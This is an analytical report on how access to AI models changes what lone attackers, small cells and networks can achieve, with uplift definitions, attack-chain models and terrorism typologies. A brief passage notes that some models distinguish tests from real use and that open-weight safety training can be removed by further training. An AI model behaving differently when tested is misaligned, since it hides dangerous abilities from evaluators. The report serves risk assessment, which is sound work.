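# How access to AI models changes what lone attackers, small cells and loose networks can do

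## Small attackers, AI access and the idea of uplift

In security research, uplift is the difference that access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model makes to what an attacker achieves. The term comes up most often in discussions of attackers with few resources: lone individuals, small cells, and loose networks of people who share a cause but have no common command. Such attackers lack things that an organisation can give its members, including expert advice and people to share the work. Chatbots now offer advice on almost any subject, and newer AI systems carry out work on a computer by themselves. This raises the question of whether AI can give a person acting alone the abilities of an organisation.

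In 2025, several AI developers released new models with additional protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. This is weaker than a finding that the models would help, and much of the research on uplift is meant to determine whether they would.

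### Models, agents and access

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer questions, summarise, translate and write computer code. Its developers train it to do these tasks instead of writing rules for them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's many small processing units. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. Models also produce false statements as fluent as true ones, which is a serious problem for users who lack the expertise to tell them apart.

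An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can act as well as converse. It uses tools, such as a web browser or the means to run programs, to work through a task in many steps with limited human supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. An agent may do some of the work that a lone attacker would still have to do after getting advice from a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents were still prone to basic errors, but its evidence stops at December 2025 and agents have been improving quickly.

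People get access to these systems in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that the provider of a hosted model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests and close accounts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used or recall the weights once they are released. The paper adds that the difference is less clear in practice, since people have misused hosted systems too.

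Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse: training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters on what goes in and comes out, monitoring, and account bans. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Most safeguards depend on the provider controlling the computers that run the model. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, safety training is the only safeguard that still applies, and users may remove it with further training.

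### The attack chain

An attack usually consists of several steps, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed. This sequence is the attack chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates on such sequences, with a separate probability for each step. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on, then

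chance that the attack succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Because the chances of completing each step multiply, a great deal of help can achieve little. In a hypothetical four-step attack, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three steps and a 2% chance of completing the last, so the whole attack succeeds 0.25% of the time. An adviser who made the first three steps certain would raise that figure to only 2%. Help that raised only the chance of completing the last step, from 2% to 50%, would bring it to 6.25%.

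A bottleneck is a step that holds back the whole chain. In earlier work that Murray and colleagues discuss, Rodriguez and colleagues counted any step of a cyberattack that takes at least a tenth of the total resources as a bottleneck, then estimated how far AI reduces the resources it requires. Outside computing, the hard step may depend on materials or on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from other practitioners and that written instructions do not fully convey. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to say how far material barriers still constrain people seeking biological and chemical weapons.

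### Uplift and its baseline

For a named actor and a named task:

uplift = outcome with AI − outcome at baseline

Uplift is the improvement over what the same actor could do without the model, using the internet, books and other people. The improvement might be in the share of attempts that succeed, the time a task takes or the quality of the result. A claim about uplift should specify both the actor and the task, because a model that helps a beginner complete a programming task may not help a professional with the same task, or the same beginner in a laboratory.

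The measured gain from a model depends on the baseline. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a task unaided, 22 complete it with a search engine, and 25 complete it with a search engine and a model. The gain is 15 percentage points over no help, but only 3 over a search engine alone, which a real attacker already has. Relative gains are also hard to interpret when the starting rate is low. A rise from one success in 1,000 to two in 1,000 doubles the success rate but adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so readers learn little from a report of "double" without the starting figure.

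Where no trial exists, analysts have to estimate the baseline. Murray and colleagues use historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, then ask a specialist to review the numbers. To test this review, they once falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer in one field, but it suggests that expert review can catch at least some bad baseline estimates.

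*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents contradictory uses of "uplift" among leading organisations. The research organisation RAND has applied the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, and the UK AI Safety Institute to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used it for improvement between one model version and the next, which involves no human performance. The paper's template for a sound claim includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the alternative used for comparison and the period of study. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas an effect can be nil or harmful. Uplift defined as a difference can be negative, for instance when a model's confident errors lead a novice to pursue a method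 that doesn't work.

Developers' own rules are vague in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, quotes one that sets its limit at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. The framework gives a baseline but doesn't say how large a difference counts as material, and the review marks it down for this omission.

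Marginal risk is similar to uplift but uses a different baseline. It is the risk that releasing a particular model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model that only matches its predecessors may therefore carry almost no marginal risk and still give a novice considerable uplift over having no AI. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own. Comparing each new model with having no AI shows the accumulated change.

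### Knowledge, willingness and use

Much of the evidence cited for or against uplift measures something else, most often what a model knows. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but a high score on expert questions does not show uplift if an attacker could have found the same facts in a textbook or cannot act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release often overstates practical usefulness. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, because some models now distinguish a test from real use.

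A refusal rate measures a model's willingness to answer. A refusal hinders the attacker little if a library or another model supplies the same thing, and an answer helps little if it is wrong. Willingness still affects uplift, because the "outcome with AI" has to refer to the model that the actor can really obtain. For a hosted model, that means the system with its safeguards, to the extent that they work. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by further training, since that actor can pass an altered copy to people without those skills.

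An attacker's chat history can prove that he consulted a model, but not what he would have managed without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. That establishes adoption, but few case records contain enough information to establish the baseline, which is how well the same operations would have gone without AI. Likewise, a lack of recorded use among some class of attackers does not prove that a model would be useless to them.

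### Four meanings of "more capability"

A statement that AI makes attackers "more capable" can refer to at least four changes. Murray and colleagues estimate each of them separately. In simplified form their model is a product:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

If 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $10,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. Doubling any one factor doubles the total, and doubling all four multiplies it by 16. The total does not show which factor changed, but the difference matters a great deal for prevention. If the number of attackers grows, people who previously could not attack now can. If attempts per attacker rise, the same people are working faster. If the chance of success rises, attackers are failing less often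 at the hard steps. If harm per success rises, they may be choosing larger targets or doing more damage once an attack has worked.

The number of attempts and their average success rate can move in opposite directions. If 100 practised attackers make one attempt each and 10% succeed, there are 10 successes. If a model then enables 100 novices to make one attempt each and 4% succeed, total successes rise to 14 while the average success rate falls from 10% to 7%. Someone who tracked only the average would conclude that attackers had become less capable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper that models AI-enabled cyber harm, avoids this error by giving the additional, AI-enabled attempts their own success rate.

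Estimates of attack volume normally start from the number of people available to attack. The same paper suggests that if AI agents run whole operations at machine speed, one person could launch orders of magnitude more attempts than such estimates allow. Volume might then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are, at least for attacks that software can carry out from start to finish. The paper includes this possibility as a caveat to its own assumptions and does not measure it.

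In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the four-factor method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, AI systems at the level of that time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. All four factors contributed across the scenarios and none was dominant. In the estimates, neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. The estimates are structured judgements rather than observations. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models standing in for experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as numbers of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

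### The 2018 forecast

The idea that AI would enlarge the set of capable attackers predates today's chatbots. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early and detailed statement of it in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. They argued from general properties of AI systems, including efficiency and scalability. A system is efficient, in their sense, if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. As efficient systems spread, more actors can carry out a given attack. If the systems are also scalable, actors who could already attack can do so at a much higher rate. Both changes make it worthwhile to attack targets that were not worth the effort before.

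Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, fraud by messages written for one particular victim. It works better than mass mailing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between reach and effectiveness. Automating the research and the writing would ease that trade-off. For physical attacks, they expected AI to let low-skill individuals do things that had required high skill, and to increase the damage that individuals or small groups could do. They also thought that anonymity and psychological distance from victims might make some people more willing to attack, a change in motive that measuring skill would not detect.

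The forecast thus covered all four factors, but it was conditional and almost entirely deductive. It looked about five years ahead and assumed that defenders would not develop adequate countermeasures. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. The argument is also strongest for attacks that software can carry out alone, because copying a program does not supply materials or practical skill. Researchers can now test the forecast against controlled trials that compare participants with and without AI access, and against recorded cases of attackers who used AI.

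## Degrees of connection between attackers

Analysts describe attackers as "lone", "networked" or "organised", but each of these words covers several properties that vary separately. *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) compares two men who commonly appear in writing on lone terrorists. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, chose his own targets, built his own bombs and had no known dealings with other militants. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009, had trained in an al-Qaeda camp and carried a device others had built. He reportedly said that al-Qaeda had directed him. Both men carried out their attacks alone, but Abdulmutallab had help preparing his.

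The degree of connection between attackers depends on at least five properties. The simplest is the number of people who take part. Contact is any exchange with others who share the cause, whether or not it leads to help. Direction is the extent to which someone outside the attack decides its target, time or method. Persistence is whether the ability to attack outlasts a failure or an arrest. The fifth is division of labour. *Assessing the Terrorist Threat* (Volders, 2016) takes its account of this from the organisation theorist Henry Mintzberg, who defines an organisation's design as the sum of the ways it splits work into tasks and then coordinates them.

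*A Typology of Lone Wolves* (Pantucci, 2011) describes attackers who had some of these properties without others. In July 2006 Jihad Hamad and Youssef el Hajdib left two bombs on German trains, but the bombs failed. Investigators had assumed an al-Qaeda cell was responsible, but they found little sign that anyone had directed or trained the pair. Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, attacked alone after regular email contact with the extremist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, whose part in the decision remained unclear. Abdulmutallab also acted alone, but under direction.

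A group's size does not determine whether it persists either. In *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, Kilberg (2012) describes the cell structure of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement that fought France. Each member knew only the person who had recruited him and the person he had recruited. French forces still worked out the structure through torture and reprisals, and destroyed the leadership. Kilberg argues that this would have been very difficult if the cells had made their own decisions without a central council.

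### Leaderless resistance

Some movements have chosen to have no centre for this reason. Ulius Louis Amoss, a former US intelligence officer, developed the idea of leaderless resistance in the early 1950s to protect CIA-supported cells in Eastern Europe from penetration. Louis Beam, a member of the Ku Klux Klan, revived it in a 1983 essay and again in 1992. He argued that a chain of command endangers everyone in it because it is so easily disclosed. He wanted like-minded people to form independent cells that worked towards the same goal without close communication. A figurehead may still publish aims and praise attacks, but the communication runs one way.

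Tom Metzger and Alex Curtis, two other American white supremacists, extended the idea to people acting alone. Borum and colleagues trace the popular use of "lone wolf" to that movement in the 1990s, but they avoid the term because it makes attackers who are often ineffectual seem powerful.

Paul Joosse, who studied the radical environmentalist Earth Liberation Front, argues that a leaderless movement can avoid the ideological disputes that plague radical groups because its supporters never have to agree on much. But Kilberg points out that cells without oversight may drift from the movement's goals and damage the cause. The movement becomes more persistent, but each cell remains fragile. When a cell fails, there is no headquarters to replace its members or pass on what they learned.

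### Types of lone attacker

Pantucci sorted attackers mainly by their contact with extremists and by whether anyone commanded them. His loner has no contact beyond reading and watching what others publish. His lone wolf acts alone but has some contact with active extremists, who may exercise something like command over him through the internet. His lone wolf pack is a small group that radicalises itself and plans without outside direction. His lone attacker is the agent of an organisation. One example is Richard Reid, who tried to detonate a shoe bomb on a flight from Paris in 2001 after al-Qaeda had trained him and supplied the device. Pantucci calls such people "one-man terror cells" and includes them mostly for contrast.

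Pantucci acknowledges that the typology rests on a small set of Islamist cases in Europe and North America. He also warns that first accounts of an attack often make the attacker look more isolated than he was. Early reports of the London bombings of 7 July 2005 described a cell that had radicalised outside any network, but later inquiries found that its members had been in contact with al-Qaeda's core.

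Borum and colleagues object that Pantucci did not derive his types from a systematic analysis of cases, and that counting packs as a form of lone terrorism blurs the definition. Their larger complaint applies to any set of boxes. Hybrid cases are probably the norm, so a typology draws sharp lines through something continuous. They propose three scales instead:

- Loneness is the extent to which the attacker conceived, planned, prepared and carried out the attack without help. It takes in both contact with others and the support they give. Support may be material, such as money, training or expert advice, or expressive, such as agreement that violence is justified.
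- Direction covers personal instruction on whether to attack, which target to choose and which means to use. An organisation may urge someone to act and leave the target entirely to him.
- Motivation runs from personal grievance to ideology. It bears on why people attack more than on how they are connected.

An attacker's position on a scale can also change between the first idea and the attack.

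The statistics depend on how connection is measured. Borum and colleagues cite a count in which unaffiliated individuals committed 43 of the 131 US terrorist attacks with identified perpetrators, or about a third, between the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the end of 2007. "Unaffiliated" here means only that the attacker belonged to no group. He may still have had friends who encouraged him or an adviser online. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) studies affiliation itself, drawing on a dataset of 319 non-Islamist perpetrators in the United States. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 sources and found that definitions and typologies were one of the field's ten main themes.

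### Whether lone attackers are alone

In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019) argue for dropping the "lone wolf" category altogether. In a three-year empirical project, they found that online and offline ties to radical milieus (loose social settings where people share and reinforce extremist views) were critical to both the motive and the capability of lone actors. They also found that most lone actors were not the stealthy and highly capable terrorists the label suggests.

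The finding about capability matters most for research on AI. If a supposedly lone attacker already gets useful help from acquaintances, an experiment that gives participants without a model only a search engine may overstate what a model would add for him, because those participants can't ask anyone for help.

Few attackers seem to be truly isolated. Borum and colleagues expect cases with no contact, inspiration or assistance at any stage to be very rare. Even Pantucci's clearest loner is a doubtful example. Roshonara Choudhry stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 after watching al-Awlaki's videos, and told police that she had acted alone. But in the same interviews she mentioned discussing things with "brothers and sisters", and she used an extremist website, though perhaps only as a reader. Still, ties that sustain a motive, or even supply some skill, differ from instructions about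 a particular attack. Schuurman and colleagues' finding supports treating isolation as the far end of a scale, where few people fall, more strongly than it supports treating everyone with ties as equally connected.

### Structures of groups

Kilberg applies a typology by the RAND scholars John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt to roughly 250 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2007. He asks whether a group has a leadership, whether that leadership controls operations centrally, and whether the group's parts specialise in different functions.

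A bureaucracy, such as Hezbollah, has leaders, central control and specialised parts. A hub-spoke group also has a leader and specialised parts, but the parts plan and carry out attacks with more autonomy. Kilberg's example is al-Qaeda before 2001. An all-channel network, such as the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines, has leaders but no central control or specialisation, and relies on dense communication among all its members. A market, such as the Earth Liberation Front, has none of these features, and its members share little more than a cause and a name. Beam recommended this structure.

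Each step from bureaucracy to market removes one feature, first central control, then specialisation, then leadership. Real groups need not lose these features in that order, which is a limit of any four-way scheme. A group can also change structure while keeping its name. Kilberg classes al-Qaeda as hub-spoke before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and as all-channel afterwards. Jackson's *Groups, Networks, or Movements* adds that analysts who disagree about whether al-Qaeda is a group or a movement will also disagree about where its boundary lies and who counts as an outsider.

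*Organizing for Resistance* (Wong, Jung and Heger, 2012) argues that groups need centralisation and specialisation to carry out large-scale, sustained violence, but that these are not enough on their own.

### RAND's scale of resources

Cybersecurity researchers more often classify attackers by what they can spend. RAND (2024) defined five operational capacity (OC) tiers in a report on protecting AI models from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions. Each tier sets a rough upper limit on one operation and includes the capacities of the tiers below it.

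| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation instead |
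| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The tiers describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A capable hacker group falls into OC2 when it makes a low-priority attempt and may reach OC3 when it commits more of its members. RAND's tier titles are only examples, and the figures for staff, time and money take precedence.

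RAND combines people, skill, money and access into a single scale, which it describes as a deliberate simplification. The drawback is clearest at OC3, which includes both a criminal crew of ten and a single disgruntled employee who has far less money and expertise but already has inside access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. The grouping is unhelpful for a study of connection, since the employee may have no accomplices. Connection and resources therefore need to be described separately. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, likewise treats organisational capacity as one of six attributes of an attacker.

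### A five-step ladder

The typologies have enough in common to support a simple ladder. Pantucci, like Borum and colleagues, separates an attacker's contacts from the instructions he receives. Pantucci's packs show that a few people can prepare together without anyone directing them, and Kilberg's bureaucracies and Pantucci's lone attackers show what changes when an organisation takes charge. The ladder has five steps, ordered by how much effort other people put into an attack.

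| Step | People preparing | Contact with others | Division of labour | Outside direction | What can outlast an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated individual | One | None; only published material | None | None | Published material |
| Individual in an online milieu | One | Two-way, with sympathisers | None | None | The milieu |
| Individual coached remotely | One, with an adviser elsewhere | Two-way, with the adviser | Between adviser and attacker | Partial or full, from the adviser | The adviser |
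| Autonomous cell | A few | Among members, perhaps with sympathisers | Possible among members | None | Members still free |
| Cell or branch directed by an organisation | One or more, with others in support | With the organisation | Across the organisation | From the organisation | The organisation |

Not every property increases with each step. For example, an autonomous cell has more people than a coached individual but receives less direction. Attacks at a higher step are also not always more damaging. Hasan killed 13 people alone, while Hamad and el Hajdib worked together and harmed no one.

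Groups between Kilberg's extremes can fall on either of the top two steps. A unit of a hub-spoke group is an autonomous cell with outside support if it picks its own target, time and method. If the hub makes those decisions, the unit belongs on the top step, because an organisation directs it. Reid and Abdulmutallab also belong there, as cells with one member.

### Hard cases

A "virtual planner" is someone who guides an attacker over the internet without meeting him. Pantucci describes a case that comes close to this, that of Nicky Reilly, a British convert to Islam who tried to bomb a restaurant in Exeter in May 2008. Reilly primed the device in the restaurant's toilet but could not open the door to get out, and it went off early. People who investigators believed were in Pakistan had found him through his YouTube channel, encouraged him to attack and advised him on making a bomb. Police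 first suspected local accomplices and arrested two men, but courts cleared both of terrorism charges.

Pantucci classes both Reilly and Hasan as lone wolves. They belong on different rungs of the ladder because Reilly's contacts gave him personal advice on method, while al-Awlaki's influence on Hasan's plans is unproven. Borum and colleagues reserve "directed" for guidance from a known member of an extremist group, so Reilly's position would be undecided until someone identified his contacts. The ladder does not require this, because the same advice is equally useful to the attacker whoever sends it.

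Attackers are harder to classify when the planner works for an organisation, because the organisation is then directing the attack from a distance. It is sensible to classify them by what the organisation provides. An attacker who receives only messages is coached remotely, even if the planner settles every detail. Once the organisation also provides money, equipment, in-person training or other people, as al-Qaeda did for Reid, the attacker belongs on the top step. This line is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates verbal or written help, which a language model can at most imitate, from other kinds of support.

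Members of a cell may also know one another only through a chat channel. In 2008 British police investigated an online death threat against the prime minister, Gordon Brown, and arrested five suspected radicals who all appear to have used the same website. One of them, Krenar Lusha, had long conversations with the main suspect. Pantucci found no evidence that the two had met and concluded that Lusha was probably acting alone, though in contact with other extremists.

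People who know each other only through an online channel can still be a cell. Kilberg notes that modern communications let dispersed people coordinate across great distances, and Borum and colleagues count virtual contact as contact. A cell is a few people who prepare an attack together, so members of a channel form one only if they share a plan. If one researches a target and another raises money for the same attack, they are a cell, even if they use pseudonyms. If they only exchange files and approval, they are individuals in an online milieu. If one member instructs another but takes no part in the attack himself, he is a remote coach. All three kinds of connection can exist in the same channel at once.

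The hardest case is a person whose only adviser is a chatbot. Borum and colleagues wrote a decade before chatbots came into wide use, but they considered the related problem of videos and postings in which extremist leaders call for violence. They describe these as static content, addressed to no particular person and involving no human interaction, and leave open how far it directs anyone. A chatbot also involves no human interaction, but it composes its answers for one user, in response to his questions, and can adjust them as he reports what went wrong. In this respect it is closer to Reilly's contacts than to a video.

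In other respects, an ordinary chatbot is much more distant than Reilly's contacts were. They sought him out and pushed him towards an attack that they apparently wanted. The chatbot has no stake in the cause and does not look for recruits. It also cannot introduce him to anyone or take over the plan if police arrest him. The provider of a hosted model may notice the conversations, but its staff would then be potential witnesses rather than associates.

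By the definitions used here, this person is connected to no one and belongs on the lowest step, with the model recorded as a resource. Researchers can then compare isolated people who use a model with people who have a human coach. There is a serious argument for placing him higher, because the same advice should give him the same chance of success whether it comes from a model or a person. But that placement would assume the model's advice is as useful as a coach's, which is what studies of uplift are meant to measure.

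Classifying an attacker whose only help comes from a chatbot as a lone attacker also suits investigators. Borum and colleagues observe that an attacker without contacts offers fewer opportunities for detection, and using a chatbot does not add an acquaintance who might go to the police. A group that released a chatbot loaded with its doctrine would have published something like an interactive manual, and its users would still be isolated. The classification would change if members of the group read the conversations and steered the replies, because users would then have a remote coach, whether or not they knew it.

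## What organisation adds to attack capability

A group can give an attacker six things he would otherwise have to find for himself: specialists, labour, money, training, review after a failure, and resolve. A lone attacker's baseline capability depends on how well he manages without them.

The most visible things an organisation adds are specialists and labour. Richard Reid and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab did not have to build the devices they carried, because al-Qaeda had other people to build them. Extra members can also prepare different parts of an attack at the same time, or replace someone who drops out. An organisation can also provide money, which buys equipment and time.

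An organisation can train its members by having them practise with someone who already has the skills. After a failed attack, it can also work out what went wrong and send someone else, whereas a lone attacker is often dead or in custody and can't correct the mistake. Resolve is harder to observe, but Schuurman and colleagues found that ties to radical milieus were critical to lone actors' motives, which suggests that even people who attack alone often get some of their resolve from others.

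An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks. It compares the San Bernardino attack of 2015, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year, which killed 130. A married couple carried out the first and a team sent by an organisation carried out the second, which fits the idea that organisation adds a great deal. The article's other comparison is between the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by the article's count, and the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. This pair fits the idea less well, because very few people took part in either attack. Competence evidently can vary as much among tiny groups as between tiny and large ones.

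### Tacit knowledge

Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), they produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, because attackers still had to acquire materials, build something that worked and deploy it without being detected. These steps are difficult partly because attackers lack tacit knowledge.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic demonstration of the importance of tacit knowledge. He followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was published and the scientists were competent, but no team succeeded from the published articles alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Those people could not always have written better instructions, because they did not know which of their habits mattered.

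In later work Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. People could write down the first kind but have not, because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that others lack it. The second is physical skill. The third comes from belonging to a community that shares a way of working. A patient adviser who answers questions could supply much of the first kind, but physical skill still requires practice.

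Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied this reasoning to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Her cases include the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. All had money and trained scientists, but their results in biology were poor for what they spent. When Soviet officials moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there received the written procedures but still needed experienced people from older sites and years of further work. Secrecy made matters worse by keeping specialists within a programme from learning from one another.

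Her argument implies that an organisation's budget and archive are poor measures of what it can do. Its members have to work together for long enough, and openly enough, to pass on skill, which is difficult for a clandestine group. The argument applies less to attacks that need little skill, such as stabbings. It also rests on a few programmes, all of which had other problems, so it cannot show how much of each failure came from missing tacit knowledge.

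### The cost of contacts

Anyone who knows about a plot can reveal it. For Kilberg, the central tension in designing a terrorist group is that organising for efficiency often competes with the need for security. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, and that plotters' need to contact others for support is one thing that helps police detect them.

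*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets over 25 years. It found that conventional law enforcement, rather than imaginative intelligence analysis, stopped most of them, especially the domestic ones.

A helper may also turn out to be working for the police. Inverse's *Lone gunmen outnumber lone wolf terrorists* reports unpublished data from Fordham Law School on 88 people who faced US federal charges related to the Islamic State. Prosecutors accused 33 of planning attacks in the United States, and undercover agents or informants were involved in 70% of those plots. The data cover only people the authorities caught, so the 70% figure is not the share of potential helpers who are informants.

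Lone actors avoid some of this exposure, but the criminologists Turner, Chermak and Freilich note that many discuss their violent intentions with family, friends or even strangers.

### A simple model of help and exposure

Adding a term for exposure to the attack chain gives a simple model of the trade-off. It is illustrative, with invented numbers:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × (1 − d)ᵏ

The step probabilities are as before, k is the number of contacts who know about the plot, and d is the chance that a given contact exposes it. If any contact exposes the plot, the attack ends.

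Suppose a lone actor with no contacts must complete five steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 7.8% (0.6⁵). If a cell's specialists raise the chance for two of the steps to 0.8, the cell's chance is 13.8% before accounting for the risk of exposure. But if the cell needs four contacts, each with a 0.15 chance of exposing the plot, the chance that none does is 52% (0.85⁴). This reduces the cell's overall chance of success to 7.2%, slightly below the lone actor's despite the cell's greater skill.

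| Attacker | Steps | Contacts | Chance that each exposes the plot | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Five at 0.6 | 0 | – | 7.8% |
| Cell, ignoring exposure | Three at 0.6, two at 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 13.8% |
| Same cell | Three at 0.6, two at 0.8 | 4 | 0.15 | 7.2% |
| Same cell, more discreet | Three at 0.6, two at 0.8 | 4 | 0.05 | 11.3% |
| Cell skilled at every step | Five at 0.8 | 4 | 0.15 | 17.1% |

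For the cell with two improved steps, the contacts are worth having if d is below the break-even value of about 0.13. The cell that improves every step does much better than the lone actor even at 0.15, so the balance depends on how much of the chain the extra people improve. An AI model would affect the result by changing the step probabilities and replacing contacts, although the provider of a hosted model might itself count as a contact.

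The formula multiplies these chances as if they were independent, but a person who is good at one step is often good at the others. If half of all lone actors had a 0.9 chance at every step and the other half 0.3, the average chance at each step would still be 0.6, but 29.6% of them would succeed instead of 7.8%, and nearly all the successes would come from the skilled half.

The contacts' risks of exposure are related too. If all four use one chat channel, and there is a 0.15 chance that police are reading it, the plot survives 85% of the time, rather than the 52% expected if the risks were independent, and the cell's chance of success is 11.8%. The same person may also bring both skill and exposure, since a stranger who offers expertise can be more useful than a friend and more likely to be an informant.

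The comparison is simplified in two other ways. The lone actor in the example is never caught in advance, although real ones often are, and the formula covers only one attempt. An organisation that made three attempts, each with the lone actor's 7.8% chance, would succeed at least once 21.6% of the time, even if it learned nothing between them.

### Whether larger plots succeed more often

*Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes*, a 2016 research brief from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. START found that the more people a plot involved, the more likely it was to succeed, which suggests that exposure does not usually cancel the benefit of extra people. Plots that required more preparatory acts were more likely to fail, as one would expect if each act is another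 chance for something to go wrong.

START counted everyone who helped with planning or preparation, including people prosecutors never charged, and treated partial success as success. Its data can only include plots that came to light, so they miss lone people who gave up without telling anyone, and the true success rate of lone plots may be lower than the recorded one. But people may also join a plot because it already looks promising, in which case the extra participants would not have caused its success.

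British data show a similar but modest difference. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared 143 convicted attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021. According to Nottingham Trent University's *Analysis of lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), 30% of lone attackers completed their plan, against 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. Most of the increase was between lone attackers and pairs. Police and security services thwarted most plots in all three categories. The sample excludes attackers who died before they could be sentenced, and the percentages count individuals, so a single successful group can count several times.

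### Deaths per attack

Success rates do not measure how much harm an attack does. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2017) compared deaths from attacks by lone attackers and by organisations in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Phillips took group attacks from the Global Terrorism Database and lone attacks from a dataset by Ramón Spaaij. He reported in *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (Good Authority, 2016) that the average group attack killed almost one person and the typical lone attack about half as many. The averages are this low because most attacks kill nobody.

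War on the Rocks reports that Spaaij found 0.62 deaths per lone attack in the countries he studied, against 1.6 per attack for all terrorist attacks. This gap is wider than the one in Phillips's summary, but Spaaij compares lone attacks with all attacks rather than with group attacks alone. His data do not include Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. According to War on the Rocks, adding him would raise the lone-actor average without closing the gap.

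The exception was the United States, where Phillips found that lone attackers were generally deadlier than groups once he allowed for other explanations. He attributes this to unusually strong counterterrorism, including the monitoring of communications and a federal police force that can follow an organisation across state lines. In the simple model, d is higher in the United States, so organising is a greater disadvantage there.

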